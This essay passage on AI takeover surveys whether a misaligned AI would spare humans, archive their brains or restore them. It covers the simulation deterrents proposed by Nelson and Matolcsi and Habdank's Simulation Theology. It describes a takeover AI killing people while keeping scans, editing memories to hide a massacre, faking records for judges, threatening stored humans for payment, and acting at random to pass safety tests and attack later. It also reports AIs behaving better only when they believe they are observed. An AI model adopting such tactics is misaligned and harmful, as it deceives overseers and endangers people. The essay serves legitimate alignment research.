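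The 2023 letter asks an AI determined to kill people to make sure it can bring them back. Chakrabarti extends the request to the whole Earth, which the AI should be able to restore to its earlier state. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov list agents that might want to revive people, including an AI that does so as a means to another goal, such as a perfect simulation of its own past. Repairing its reputation would be another such goal.

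### Brains, traces and whole histories

The most reliable method is to preserve each brain before it decays. Turchin and Chernyakov report that tissue could last for millions of years at about −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Chemical fixatives can preserve a brain without refrigeration, and they spread through it faster if it is sliced first, as Lenin's was in Moscow. A machine could later scan the tissue and run the mind as a program.

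Frozen brains might not last until the AI met anyone, since Hanson and colleagues expect that to take 200 million to 2 billion years. Data could last that long if the AI kept copying it and correcting errors. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, supposes that a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bytes. Ten billion minds would then need

10¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁵ bytes.

In his letter, Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of matter could hold exabytes of data (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). At one milligram per exabyte, an archive of everyone would weigh 10 kilograms, compared with 100 billion tons for a habitat.

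Making the archive would be much harder than keeping it. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that killed ten billion at once would have to collect more than 160 years' worth of brains before they decayed. When Turchin argued in the later forum discussion that scanning would be expensive for a very young AI, a commenter replied that freezing or chemical fixation should be cheap. Turchin and Chernyakov report that the ingredients for simple fixation start at a few dollars per brain, but that these chemicals seem to damage the connections between neurons, which a scan would probably need.

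An AI that had preserved no brains could try to reconstruct people from what they left behind. Turchin suggests collecting DNA from graves, furniture, paper and soil, along with writings, photographs and videos. The AI would then adjust a general model of the human mind until it behaved like the dead person. He expects a rough result, something like a very advanced chatbot.

Even a thorough record of someone's life contains much less information than a scan. Turchin and Chernyakov think recording a life in detail could take tens of terabytes. Fifty terabytes is 5 percent of the 10¹⁵ bytes Turchin allows for a mind, and hardly anyone records that much. The AI could fill in some of the rest from its general knowledge of human brains, but it couldn't recover a private memory that left no trace.

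The traces also decay, so Turchin and Chernyakov expect an AI to begin its archaeology quickly. They add that it should leave the Earth intact when it builds a Dyson sphere, because the planet holds the evidence. An AI that killed everyone and then mined the Earth would destroy most of what it needed to reconstruct them.

Turchin's most ambitious proposal is to simulate all of human history. The AI starts from known conditions, gives simulated people the DNA and upbringing of the real ones, and steers events toward known outcomes, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. When someone dies in the simulation, the AI saves their mind and later wakes them in a simulated afterlife, perhaps one that matches their religion, where they gradually learn what has happened.

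Simulating everyone makes better use of the evidence than reconstructing people one at a time. If the AI learns that a town had a tower, it learns something about the memories of everyone who lived there. Turchin thinks the project would need no more than one solar system's resources. By Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could run about 67,000 complete histories per second.

Even at that speed, the AI could not find the right history by chance. If just 100 independent yes-or-no events had to come out correctly, it would need about 10³⁰ runs, which would take 600 quadrillion years. If it instead steered the simulation by checking each event as it happened and rerunning only the wrong ones, it would need about 200 short attempts.

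Rerunning history would also repeat its suffering. Turchin proposes switching off experience when pain becomes unbearable and estimating the pain's effects on the person instead. He concedes this makes the copy less accurate. If a night of toothache once led someone to pay for a dental implant, the AI can simulate the night and predict the decision, or skip the night and pick the decision at random. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to skip the pain unless it thought a judge might object.

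### What no computer can recover

Steering works only for events that left evidence. For example, Turchin says we may never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father. If the surviving evidence fits both possibilities equally well, more computing cannot show which one happened. Turchin and Chernyakov say this uncertainty grows exponentially further back in time. They expect the method to work well for people who lived recently, but to become inadequate beyond some point in the past.

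A little missing information is enough to prevent the AI from reconstructing someone exactly. Suppose it has to guess the answers to 33 independent yes-or-no questions about each person. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2³³, or about one in 8.6 billion, so of ten billion reconstructed people, only about one would be exactly right. People forget and change more than this in an ordinary week, so a few wrong guesses might not matter. But the AI would have to guess almost everything about someone who lived before writing was invented.

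Turchin's solution depends on the existence of other universes. Suppose Bob remembers that his dead friend was called John S., but not whether the surname was Smith or Simpson. A quantum coin toss decides which name to use when recreating him, and Bob gets John Simpson, although his friend was John Smith. In another universe, where the friend was Simpson, another Bob makes the same toss. Across all the universes, the number of Smiths recreated equals the number who died, and the same is true of Simpsons. But a visitor to the first Bob's universe would still find Simpson instead of Smith.

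Even a perfect scan might not bring back the same person. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish informational identity, which is how similar two minds are, from observer identity, which is whether an exact copy of you would be you. Researchers could measure the similarity, but nobody knows how to test whether the copy is the same person. Turchin thinks that if there is no soul, a copy that cannot tell itself from the original is probably the same person, but he and Chernyakov still advise preserving anything that might matter to identity.

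Later AIs may not care about any of this. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a weaker goal, "immortality-for-others", which requires only that the reconstructed person satisfy the people who remember the original. They note that forgetting makes this easier because the reconstruction has fewer expectations to meet. Alien AIs would have no memories of any particular human, so they might accept any believable population. An AI that wanted only to impress them would have little reason to bring back the people it had killed instead of inventing new ones.

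### Whether restoration repairs the record

Turchin told proto.life that alien AIs will judge an AI by its behavior in earlier interactions. An AI that destroyed humanity and later brought people back would still be judged for the destruction. Bringing them back would be weak evidence of good character, because the AI would do so after learning that somebody cared, when it had little to lose and a lot to gain.

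In the earlier example, the judge gave an AI that had destroyed humanity about a 9 percent chance of being reliable. Suppose that once destroyers learn that the judge cares whether they restore humanity, 99 percent of the reliable ones and 90 percent of the exploitative ones do so. By Bayes' rule, restoring humanity raises the judge's estimate from 9 percent to 10 percent, while refusing lowers it to 1 percent. A destroyer therefore has good reason to restore humanity if a judge expects it, but the judge will still trust it far less than an AI that spared humanity, which had a 52 percent chance of being reliable.

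Brain scans made before the killing are better evidence. An AI that stored scans of ten billion people when no other AI was watching made an effort to satisfy other AIs it might never meet, and a trading partner might value that foresight. But the scans also show that the AI considered killing acceptable as long as it kept a backup, which might not reassure a partner that could end up at its mercy.

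The judge would also have to decide whether the scans were genuine. Agreement among people's memories would prove little, because a computer that can reconstruct a history can also invent one. The AI could produce billions of people who all remembered the same events, including an unavoidable disaster from which it had saved them.

According to the 2023 letter, people whom an AI had killed and brought back would trust it much less than people it had spared. They would therefore be hostile witnesses if visitors interviewed them. The AI could avoid this by restoring them from scans made before its attack and never telling them about the attack. Simulated people are even easier to alter than living ones, because the AI can stop the program, remove a memory and start again. It could also run the simulation only while visitors were present.

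The letter warns that aliens might be able to tell recently created humans from the survivors of an exterminated civilization. The aliens might have picked up Earth's radio signals or be watching Earth now. If human broadcasts stopped in one century and resumed a million years later, listeners would notice the gap, and the AI couldn't take back signals that had already left Earth.

But only fairly close listeners are likely to have noticed. A million-watt television transmitter is 20 million times weaker than the old Arecibo radar was along its beam. At 500 million light-years, 200 times as far away as Andromeda, the transmitter's signal would be about 800 billion times fainter than the radar's would be in Andromeda. Distant aliens would probably have to visit Earth to find out. If it were still there, they might find the gap in its ruins and sediments, but the AI would have had a very long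 time to tamper with those too.

### Selling stored humans to aliens

An AI might also save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Nate Soares agreed that this is plausible in the discussion following his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, but he considers it an exotic possibility, separate from the question of why an indifferent AI would kill people, and he counts it as death. Another participant said it wouldn't be killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts uploading someone, which means scanning their brain and running it on a computer, as death unless the person agrees to it or would agree on reflection.

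A commenter asked why aliens would be any more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, and suggested that there may be many aliens, so some might care even if the average one doesn't. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argued that most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Aliens with similarly varied interests might pay enough for an AI to keep the scans.

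A sale requires less trust than a treaty. The buyers can run the scans on their own computers, where the seller cannot edit them, and they never have to deal with the AI again. But they couldn't be sure the scans came from real people. They might also hesitate to pay much for something the AI, or an earlier buyer, could copy and resell at almost no cost.

The fate of the people in the archive would depend on who bought them. A kind buyer might give them a world to live in, but an AI that cared only about the price would sell them to a cruel buyer just as readily. It might also threaten to harm them unless it was paid. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers it unlikely that anyone would want to harm a powerless group of humans, but mentions threats as one possible motive and expects the results to be worse than death.

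### Archiving people instead of sparing them

The table compares three policies. Its estimates of the share of resources for preserving the Earth and for keeping people only as uploads come from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

| | Spare humanity | Scan, kill and restore on demand | Destroy humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 100 billion tons for a habitat, or the whole Earth | About 10 kilograms of storage, plus scanning machines | None |
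| Share of the AI's long-run resources | Less than a billionth | About a trillionth | None |
| Evidence for later AIs | Living witnesses and an unbroken history | Scans that the AI could have edited, and a massacre to explain | A massacre to explain |
| Outcome for people | They live, perhaps badly | They die, and copies of them may live later | They die, and rough imitations may live later |

If stored people satisfy later AIs as well as living ones do, the track-record argument favors killing everyone and keeping the archive. Let r be the share of the benefit of sparing humans that an archive would also earn. If we ignore the small amount of matter the archive needs, sparing people is better than archiving them when

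m × d × V × (1 − r) > C.

With m at 1 percent and d at one percentage point, V must be more than 10,000 times C for the AI to spare people instead of destroying them. If an archive provides 90 percent of the benefit, V must be more than 100,000 times C for the AI to choose sparing over archiving. If the archive provides all of the benefit, no V is large enough for the AI to choose sparing.

An archive also weakens Turchin's argument that an AI should wait because killing humanity is irreversible. The commenter who debated him thought an AI would lose little by wiping people out if it kept a few yottabytes (10²⁴ bytes each) of data on their genomes and the wiring of their brains. He compared this to wiping out bacteria when you know you can recreate anything useful they might have provided. But Turchin had already pointed out that the AI would be keeping humans to avoid a small risk to itself,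 rather than to gain something from them. The archive would have to satisfy whoever posed that risk, and it might not do so even if it contained everything the AI could want to know.

The AI would need to be very confident that its judges would accept an archive. If V is 1 percent of everything the AI could ever have, then m × d × V is a millionth of its future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive, perhaps only in a shelter, would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of its resources. Even if sparing people took a full billionth, the AI would do better to spare them unless it expected an archive to earn more than 99.9 percent of the benefit. These figures assume a patient AI with no close competitors, whereas an AI in a race might lose everything because of the delay.

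A racing AI would also find it hardest to scan everyone, and Turchin's reply about expense is strongest in this case. To scan everyone, the AI would probably have to keep people alive until it had enough machines, and by then it would have less to gain by killing them. It could avoid the wait by scanning a thousand people and letting everyone else die. Whether that was enough would again depend on what its judges would accept.

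Judges who wanted AIs to spare their makers could refuse to give any credit for restoration. Turchin similarly suggested that humans who might one day judge AIs should announce in advance that an AI that merely freezes everyone does not count as friendly. Such a rule is hard to keep because, once the killing has happened, judges who care about people will want the archive restored and may be willing to reward the AI for doing it. An AI that foresees this can kill people and expect to be rewarded later.

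Giving no credit would also leave an AI that had already killed humanity with no reason to keep its archive. Partial credit could encourage both sparing people and restoring them. If restoration earned half as much as sparing, the AI in the last example would still gain 500 times more by sparing people than it gave up. Judges could enforce this difference only if they could tell survivors from copies, which an AI that had killed everyone would try to prevent.

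## The AI that may itself be in a test

Someone simulating an AI's whole world could easily tell surviving humans from copies. They could watch the AI decide what to do with its makers, then reward or punish it immediately.

A judge like this simplifies the argument, because the AI never has to meet anyone later and the judge doesn't have to guess how the AI would treat a partner from how it treats humans. The AI has to estimate the chance that it is in such a world and the reward there for sparing people, instead of m × d × V. But an AI in base reality has no such judge, so the argument protects real people only if their AI suspects it might be in a simulation.

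### Nelson's promise

In 2007, on a mailing list about AI, Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion as a deterrent. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware.

Nelson suggested making a public promise now. If the friendly future arrived, he would ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue, with the beliefs and observations it would have had in the other future, and run the copy until it thought it was about to destroy humanity. If the copy went ahead, Nelson would switch it off before it finished C, but if it made itself friendly instead, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy. Nelson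 also offered a second promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as if he had made that one.

The example works well because a calculation is just as complete when a simulated AI does it. Suppose the rogue has a 99 percent chance of finishing C if it destroys humanity and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't, but no chance if it attacks people inside Nelson's simulation. If s is the probability it gives to being in the simulation, it does better to spare people when

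0.95 > 0.99 × (1 − s),

which holds if s is more than about 4 percent.

In his 2007 blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson compared his proposal to a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga himself wouldn't surrender.

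Nelson thought his plan had a small chance of working but was worth trying. The rogue AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, although he noted that it could still change its mind and recreate people later. Its builders might program it to assume that its world was real. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it.

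Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". An AI with easily satisfied goals that thought it might well be in a simulation might do whatever it expected its simulators to reward. In his letter, Turchin built on Nelson's proposal by adding that the test might have an unknown number of levels, so an AI released from one simulation would have to wonder whether it was in another.

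### Ten planets for one

A paperclip maximizer is harder to influence because simulated paperclips may not count toward its goal, and that goal has no upper limit. In 2024 David Matolcsi proposed a version meant to work even on this kind of AI, in which surviving humans would reward it with real planets.

Suppose humans keep control of their AI and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many civilizations on the verge of building powerful AI, and let misaligned AIs take over in the simulations. To earn a reward, an AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators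 then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in base reality. An AI that harms people, or that stalls while it looks for signs of a simulation, gets at best a computer to run on.

An AI in base reality that made the same change could go on to conquer everything except the Earth. It would become more and more confident that its world was real, but by then it would already have bound itself.

The deal therefore avoids the problem of Parfit's hitchhiker. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people shouldn't let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the universe, partly because an AI indifferent to them probably wouldn't value keeping its word. In Matolcsi's deal the AI has to keep its side first, so the simulators have to be trustworthy.

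If s is again the probability the AI gives to being in the simulation, sparing the Earth loses it one planet with probability 1 − s and wins it ten with probability s. The AI gains on average if

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s),

or s > 1/11, about 9 percent. This assumes that the AI values every planet equally however many it has, that the simulators pay up, and that an AI they don't reward gets nothing it wants. It also assumes that the AI loses only the planet, and that a simulated planet is worth nothing to it. If giving up a simulated planet hurt as much as giving up a real one, the threshold would be 1/10.

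Matolcsi also put a price on killing people and keeping copies of them. If the AI found it necessary to kill everyone but ran their uploads in a virtual world, he would still pay two planets, provided the copies were conscious. Suppose the uploads take almost no resources. The AI should then always make them, and it should leave people alive if the other eight planets are worth it:

8 × s > 1 × (1 − s),

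or s > 1/9. Paying a fifth as much for copies barely weakens the case for sparing people.

People would be in much more danger during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to how many people it killed, but he concedes that an AI racing for control of the universe might accept a smaller reward if using weapons of mass destruction improved its chances of winning.

### Threats, tests and rewards

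In the comments on Armstrong's list, Yudkowsky dismissed Miller's 2012 warning about simulators as blackmail. He used the word to mean spending resources to change what someone does when the outcome is no better for them than if you had spent nothing. A sensible AI ignores blackmail, because if AIs ignore it, nobody has a reason to build the simulations. When a commenter asked what would happen if the blackmailers resolved to carry out their threats anyway, Yudkowsky replied that a wise agent would ignore that resolution too, and every later move of the same kind.

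*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a case that shows why refusing can be the better policy. A predictor who is always right tells you that either you will send it $100 or you have a condition that will harm you later in life, but not both. Paying would be good news about your health, but it wouldn't cure anything, so a policy of paying only loses money. The paper also argues that even a superintelligence might reason badly in cases like this, because a flaw that matters only in rare situations need not hurt its performance elsewhere. If so, an AI might give in to simulators even when it shouldn't.

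The commenter DanielLC thought the simulation was better understood as a test that people would run to find out whether an AI was safe to release. They would want to know this even if AIs ignored threats. Another commenter pointed out that an AI unable to tell the test from its release could choose at random each time, with even odds of behaving well. It would then have a 25 percent chance of passing the test and attacking after release, while an AI that always behaved the same way would have no chance. Matolcsi's simulators would make this strategy harder by checking whether the AI had really changed its code.

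Some people might also punish a simulated AI simply because they thought it deserved to be punished. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be different from blackmail, since they wouldn't be trying to change anyone's behavior.

A reward is easier to defend than a threat. If nobody ran Matolcsi's simulations, a paperclip maximizer would get no planets in the worlds where humans win, so the offer can only improve its position. Nelson's promise also leaves the rogue no worse off if the rogue cares only that C gets finished somewhere, because without the promise nobody in the friendly future would finish it. For an AI that cares about what each of its copies experiences, the promise is more like a threat, since Nelson would create copies and then switch some of them off.

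### What the survivors could afford

Nate Soares had already argued that advanced decision theory wouldn't make an AI generous. A paperclip-making AI that cooperates with a copy of itself does so because it gets more paperclips that way. It would betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. People who release an AI in the vague hope that it will share the universe are like the rock, because they release it whether or not it will share.

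He also considered a plan in which humans ask an AI for half the universe and use that half to simulate and reward copies of it. If the copies get 1 percent of the universe, the AI ends up with 51 percent by cooperating and 100 percent by refusing. Matolcsi agrees that this plan fails. His own version asks for one planet and offers more than one in return, with those planets coming from worlds where humans solved alignment on their own.

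That makes it an acausal trade between possible worlds. The humans who win in their own world reward the AI they simulate because they predict that AIs like it would otherwise have destroyed people elsewhere. The AI spares the Earth because it predicts this reward.

The trade can be worked out without asking whether the AI thinks it is in a simulation. Let a be the chance that humans keep control, N the number of simulations they then run, and R the planets they pay in each. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips, wherever they are, should spare the Earth if

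a × N × R > (1 − a) × 1.

If *a* is 20 percent, the survivors have to give away more than four planets in total. Running a thousand times as many simulations makes the AI more confident that it is in one, but this doesn't help if each simulated AI then gets a thousandth as much. Soares similarly said that an AI that cares about the outside world doesn't care how many copies of it are in simulations.

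Soares doubted that *a* is anywhere near 20 percent. People may be 20 percent confident of success because they don't know the outcome, even though it is nearly settled. In his example, success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, so the survivors would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets for each one they saved.

Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three galaxies, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. That implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, and each star has as much solid matter as Turchin assumes for the inner Solar System, saving the Earth would take about 13 times as much matter as the survivors could ever collect. But if the AI could house everyone in Turchin's habitat without delay, the survivors could compensate the AI with about one five-billionth of what they had.

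Matolcsi replied that the odds of survival needn't be calculated from today. Humans in worlds where history diverged 200 years ago might have done much better, and they could offer resources too, as could other species. Another participant imagined a pool of civilizations that each promise a millionth of their resources if they survive. Even if only one in a thousand survives, and AIs demand a thousand times what they give up, the pool could secure a trillionth of the resources in each world where a member died. Soares answered that the failures might be closely linked. If alignment is too hard for nearly every civilization like ours, hardly any will survive to contribute.

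The survivors might also not want to make the trade. They would normally give up more planets than they saved, which Matolcsi admits is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to fill the universe with as much good as possible. Soares thought humans would have better uses for their resources. But the trade doesn't need everyone's support, and Matolcsi says he would put a lot of his own resources into it.

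### When more is at stake in base reality

An AI with unbounded goals might act as if its world were real even if it thought it was probably in a simulation, because it could win the whole reachable universe in the real world but only ten planets in the simulation.

This would be decisive if sparing people meant giving up the universe. Matolcsi asks the AI to give up only the Earth, so it has to compare one planet with ten, and it can conquer everything else either way. But if working around people delays the AI by a year, it loses three galaxies, which on the figures above contain as much solid matter as 600 billion Earths. No AI would risk that for ten planets unless it was almost certain it was in a simulation.

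Matolcsi's answer is to pay more. Allowing for aliens who might take territory in the meantime, he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of everything it could reach. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million. Assuming that humans and the AI would control equally large regions, sparing people is then worthwhile if

a × 10⁻⁷ > (1 − a) × 10⁻⁸,

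so humans need a better than 1 in 11 chance of keeping control. With Ord's smaller loss, about 1 in 500 is enough. If the delay lasted ten years, Matolcsi's upper estimate would require humans to be more likely to win than the AI.

An AI that mainly wanted to survive would be much easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humans. He would give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them. Suppose sparing people in base reality lowers the AI's chance of survival by two percentage points. It should still spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is above about 7 percent.

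But this AI might instead be able to conquer the universe, run a huge number of simulations of its own youth, and let all of those copies live. If it planned to do this, it would expect to survive in most of the simulations it might be in, whatever it did to people. Matolcsi doesn't know how to weigh this possibility. He thinks it might stop the AI from handing over power, but that leaving people alive would take so few resources that the AI should probably do it anyway.

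### Could the AI tell?

Soares expects an AI to recognize when it is in base reality, because it would find far more computing power there than in any human simulation. It could also watch how a real stock market responded to superintelligent trading, or set itself problems, such as factoring enormous numbers, that nobody could solve without a great deal of computing.

These checks would probably expose any simulation humans could build today. They work less well against a civilization that controls thousands of galaxies, which could supply the computing power, interfere with the AI's senses or even its thoughts, or use a real planet where life had evolved. The simulators also don't have to keep up the illusion for long, because the AI must commit itself before it runs these checks.

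Soares's subtler objection was that the simulators couldn't match the range of AIs that really arise. If a gas started in one corner of a box and has spread throughout it, inventing a plausible arrangement of its molecules is easy, but almost none of the invented arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators could likewise invent plausible AIs that real history almost never produces. If they have N bits more uncertainty about which AIs arise than physics itself leaves, a typical real AI appears in their simulations 2ᴺ times less often than it would if they could match physics exactly, or about a billion times less often when N is 30.

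Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. It doesn't know whether real histories tend to produce planets with Earth's gravity, creators with two eyes, or a lab run by someone with a particular name. Each of these details is as surprising in base reality as in a simulation, so the AI can't use them to work out which one it is in. If half of all civilizations solve alignment and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover, a young AI should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation. Neither convinced the other, and each said he was willing to bet $100 on a panel of judges' decision.

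Matolcsi is right about an AI that can't calculate which histories physics favors. Soares's objection gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable, so the AI has to commit to the deal early. Turchin's advice to put off irreversible acts is therefore partly bad for people. An AI that followed it would put off killing them, but it would also put off committing to the deal, and under Matolcsi's rules an AI that waits to learn more loses the reward.

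Good simulations would also need simulated people, many of whom might suffer during the takeovers. Matolcsi would prefer unconscious imitations or volunteers playing parts. If the AI could detect these substitutes, he would give everyone in the simulations an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

### Simulators who want something else

The commenter nigerweiss suggested in 2012 that an AI might equally be controlled by a "dark lord of the matrix" who would destroy it for not building cheesecakes. Soares asked why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for skill at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If everything the simulators might want has an equally likely opposite, the AI can ignore all of these possible wishes.

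DanielLC answered that people have an obvious reason to test an AI before releasing it, but nobody has an obvious reason to demand cheesecakes. Matolcsi expected the descendants of a civilization like ours to be among the most likely to simulate this moment in its history. He also hoped that his proposal would be evidence, since an AI that read it would know that some humans intended to reward AIs for sparing humanity.

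The most likely alternative to these kind simulators is AIs running histories for research. Such researchers might be common, but they wouldn't weaken the case for sparing people, because an AI that spares simulated people in front of an indifferent researcher loses nothing it values. Only simulators who reward killing would weaken it. Suppose an AI gives a 50 percent probability to base reality, where sparing people means giving up one planet, 10 percent to simulators who give it ten planets for sparing people, and the rest to researchers. Sparing people then gains it one planet on average and loses it half a planet. It would stop being worthwhile only if the AI gave more than a 5 percent probability to simulators who reward a massacre with ten planets.

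It's hard to see which simulators would want an AI not to spare humanity. Someone who wanted gold obelisks would reward the AI for building them, and it could do that and spare humanity too. Soares makes a stronger point that simulators with many different wishes would compete for the same AI's resources, and humans have no special advantage. They may not need one if they ask only for a planet, but a demand that slowed the AI down would face stiffer competition.

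### An engineered belief in an observer

Nelson and Matolcsi hoped that an AI would work out for itself that someone might be watching. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AIs on Simulation Theology, a worldview that includes such an observer.

In this worldview, our universe is a simulation run by an outside optimizer, which uses human lives to train a network much as engineers use simulated robots. The training needs people to live freely and in varied ways. An AI that killed them, controlled them or made them all alike would spoil the data, and the optimizer might then end the simulation and the AI with it. The AI can't take humanity's place, because its actions aren't part of the training, and it has no chance of being let out. Habdank hypothesizes that an AI given a purpose, a stake in humanity's future and an observer it can't deceive will behave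 better than one given any of these alone.

Habdank also gives a condition for when a harmful plan is a bad bet:

p × q × L > G,

where p is the AI's confidence in the worldview, q the chance that the plan would make the optimizer intervene or end the simulation, L the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. If p is 5 percent and q is 10 percent, L has to be more than 200 times G. Habdank argues that the AI can't estimate q, because it can't see how much harm the optimizer tolerates, and should therefore do none. But the worldview also treats all of human history as part of the simulation. An AI could look at the wars and massacres that didn't end it and conclude that q is small for anything short of extermination.

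Yudkowsky's objection to blackmail doesn't really apply to this optimizer, which would end a worthless simulation to save resources, not to influence anyone. But the worldview has a weaker foundation than Matolcsi's deal, because nobody has any evidence of an optimizer that trains on human lives, while humans could one day build the simulations Matolcsi describes, and some say they want to. Habdank wants developers to tell the AI about this lack of evidence and present the worldview as an open hypothesis.

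The paper reports no empirical results, and Habdank has not trained a model on the worldview. It cites other researchers' tests, including a set in which Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This supports the idea that believing it is being watched can improve an AI's behavior, but it also suggests that the AI may behave worse if it loses that belief. Habdank also warns that an AI might treat suffering as useful training data, resist being shut down because it thought the simulation needed it, obey someone who claimed to speak for the optimizer, or only pretend to hold the worldview.

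Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One would get the full worldview. Others would get only the observer, only a threat of shutdown, an invented cosmology unrelated to alignment, or the worldview's commitments written as plain rules. A first round could use prompts instead of training. Habdank writes that developers should prefer the plain rules if they work as well as the full worldview.
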